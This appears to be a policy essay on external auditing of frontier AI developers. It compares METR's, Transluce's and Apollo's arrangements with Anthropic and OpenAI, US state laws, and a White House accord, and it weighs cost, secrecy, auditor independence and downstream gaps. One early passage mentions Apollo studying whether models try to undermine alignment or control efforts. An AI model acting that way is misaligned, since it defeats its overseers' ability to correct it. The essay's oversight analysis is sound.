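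Apollo Research has a broader remit. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. They will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. In September, Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every deployment. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it hoped to do this kind of work, but a test of a finished model cannot measure how much of a company's model use is monitored.

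OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

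According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common practice for security flaws and protects users. But the assessors' report may then describe a configuration that OpenAI has already replaced, so it should include the dates of both the test and the fix.

### State laws and the White House accord

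Illinois will be the first US state to require frontier AI audits. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as governance, but a developer could change its prompts and filters hundreds of times between audits.

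California and New York rely on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises both laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also requires a published framework but allows only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

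Both laws address severe harm. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but a change to a product's refund rules is unlikely to count as one. Brundage and colleagues find that the two laws fully cover information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. The laws do not cover harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

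The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards exist, and the audits themselves have no deadline.

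Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. A developer could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and would benefit from the accreditation the article recommends. The gap is real regardless, but accreditation is only one way to close it.

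| Arrangement | Live configurations | Customers' deployments | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Within reach of employee-like access, but not the subject of the November reports | Not the subject of the November reports | METR's staff could notice changes while they have access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not on the list of access | Outside the pilot | Six weeks only, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
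| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal use of its models | Outside the pilot's four areas | Four months only |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on how the auditor works | The duty applies only to large developers | One audit a year |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks, without an audit | The duties apply to developers | Incident reports; in California, also reports on substantially modified models |
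| White House accord | Technical controls, with no set method of audit | Not among the dated commitments | No schedule for repeat audits |

### Cost, secrecy and independence

Large developers can afford these audits. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in New York's law. The firm that sells the refund assistant might not be able to afford that, but it would not need an audit of training runs and computing hardware. A test of its one product, like those in Singapore's pilot, should cost far less.

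Developers have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but other industries let outsiders examine sensitive information without publishing it. In mergers, for example, a "clean team" studies confidential records and stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on company premises or on monitored devices. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

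Redaction is harder to resolve because it limits what readers can check. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. That is much better than silent removal, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator that also received the complete findings could judge whether the redactions protected trade secrets or merely avoided embarrassment.

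A developer that pays its auditor may get a more favourable report, even if the fee does not depend on the result, because the auditor may hope for more work. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They recommend disclosing financial ties, barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

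An assessor that takes no payment from a developer can still depend on it in other ways. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of access would address this dependence more directly than changing how assessors are paid.

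### What a developer's auditor cannot see

None of these remedies would let a developer's auditor see the whole refund assistant. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out companies that only deploy or integrate other companies' models. They count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's abilities, for instance by adding tools, but connecting a model to a bank's refund system would probably not qualify.

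The software firm's prompt reaches the model provider's servers, so an auditor there might technically be able to read it but might not be allowed to. When Anthropic's engineers investigated faults in 2025, the company's privacy rules limited their access to conversations, and METR's employee-like access presumably has similar limits. The bank's ledger, its staff procedures and most of its documents never reach the provider.

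Auditing the developer first is still reasonable, because one audit can support thousands of products. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model that company relies on. They expect that separate assessments of how systems perform in particular high-risk settings will supplement developer audits.

US financial regulators' guidance on model risk would not fill the gap for the bank because, as Srivastava notes, the version issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. Desai points to a commercial alternative from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. It combines an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. The software firm could buy this service voluntarily, but the tests would still miss a harmful prompt that was live for only two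 weeks unless the testers also examined the firm's change records.

A certificate that lapses after material changes could connect the two kinds of audit. The software firm could list the model provider's certificate as a critical dependency of its own test results. If the provider changed a hidden filter and the certificate lapsed, the firm would know to repeat its refund tests without learning what the filter did. The provider would have to announce each lapse promptly, and its auditor would have to treat changes that matter to a refund assistant as material, even if they did not affect catastrophic risk.
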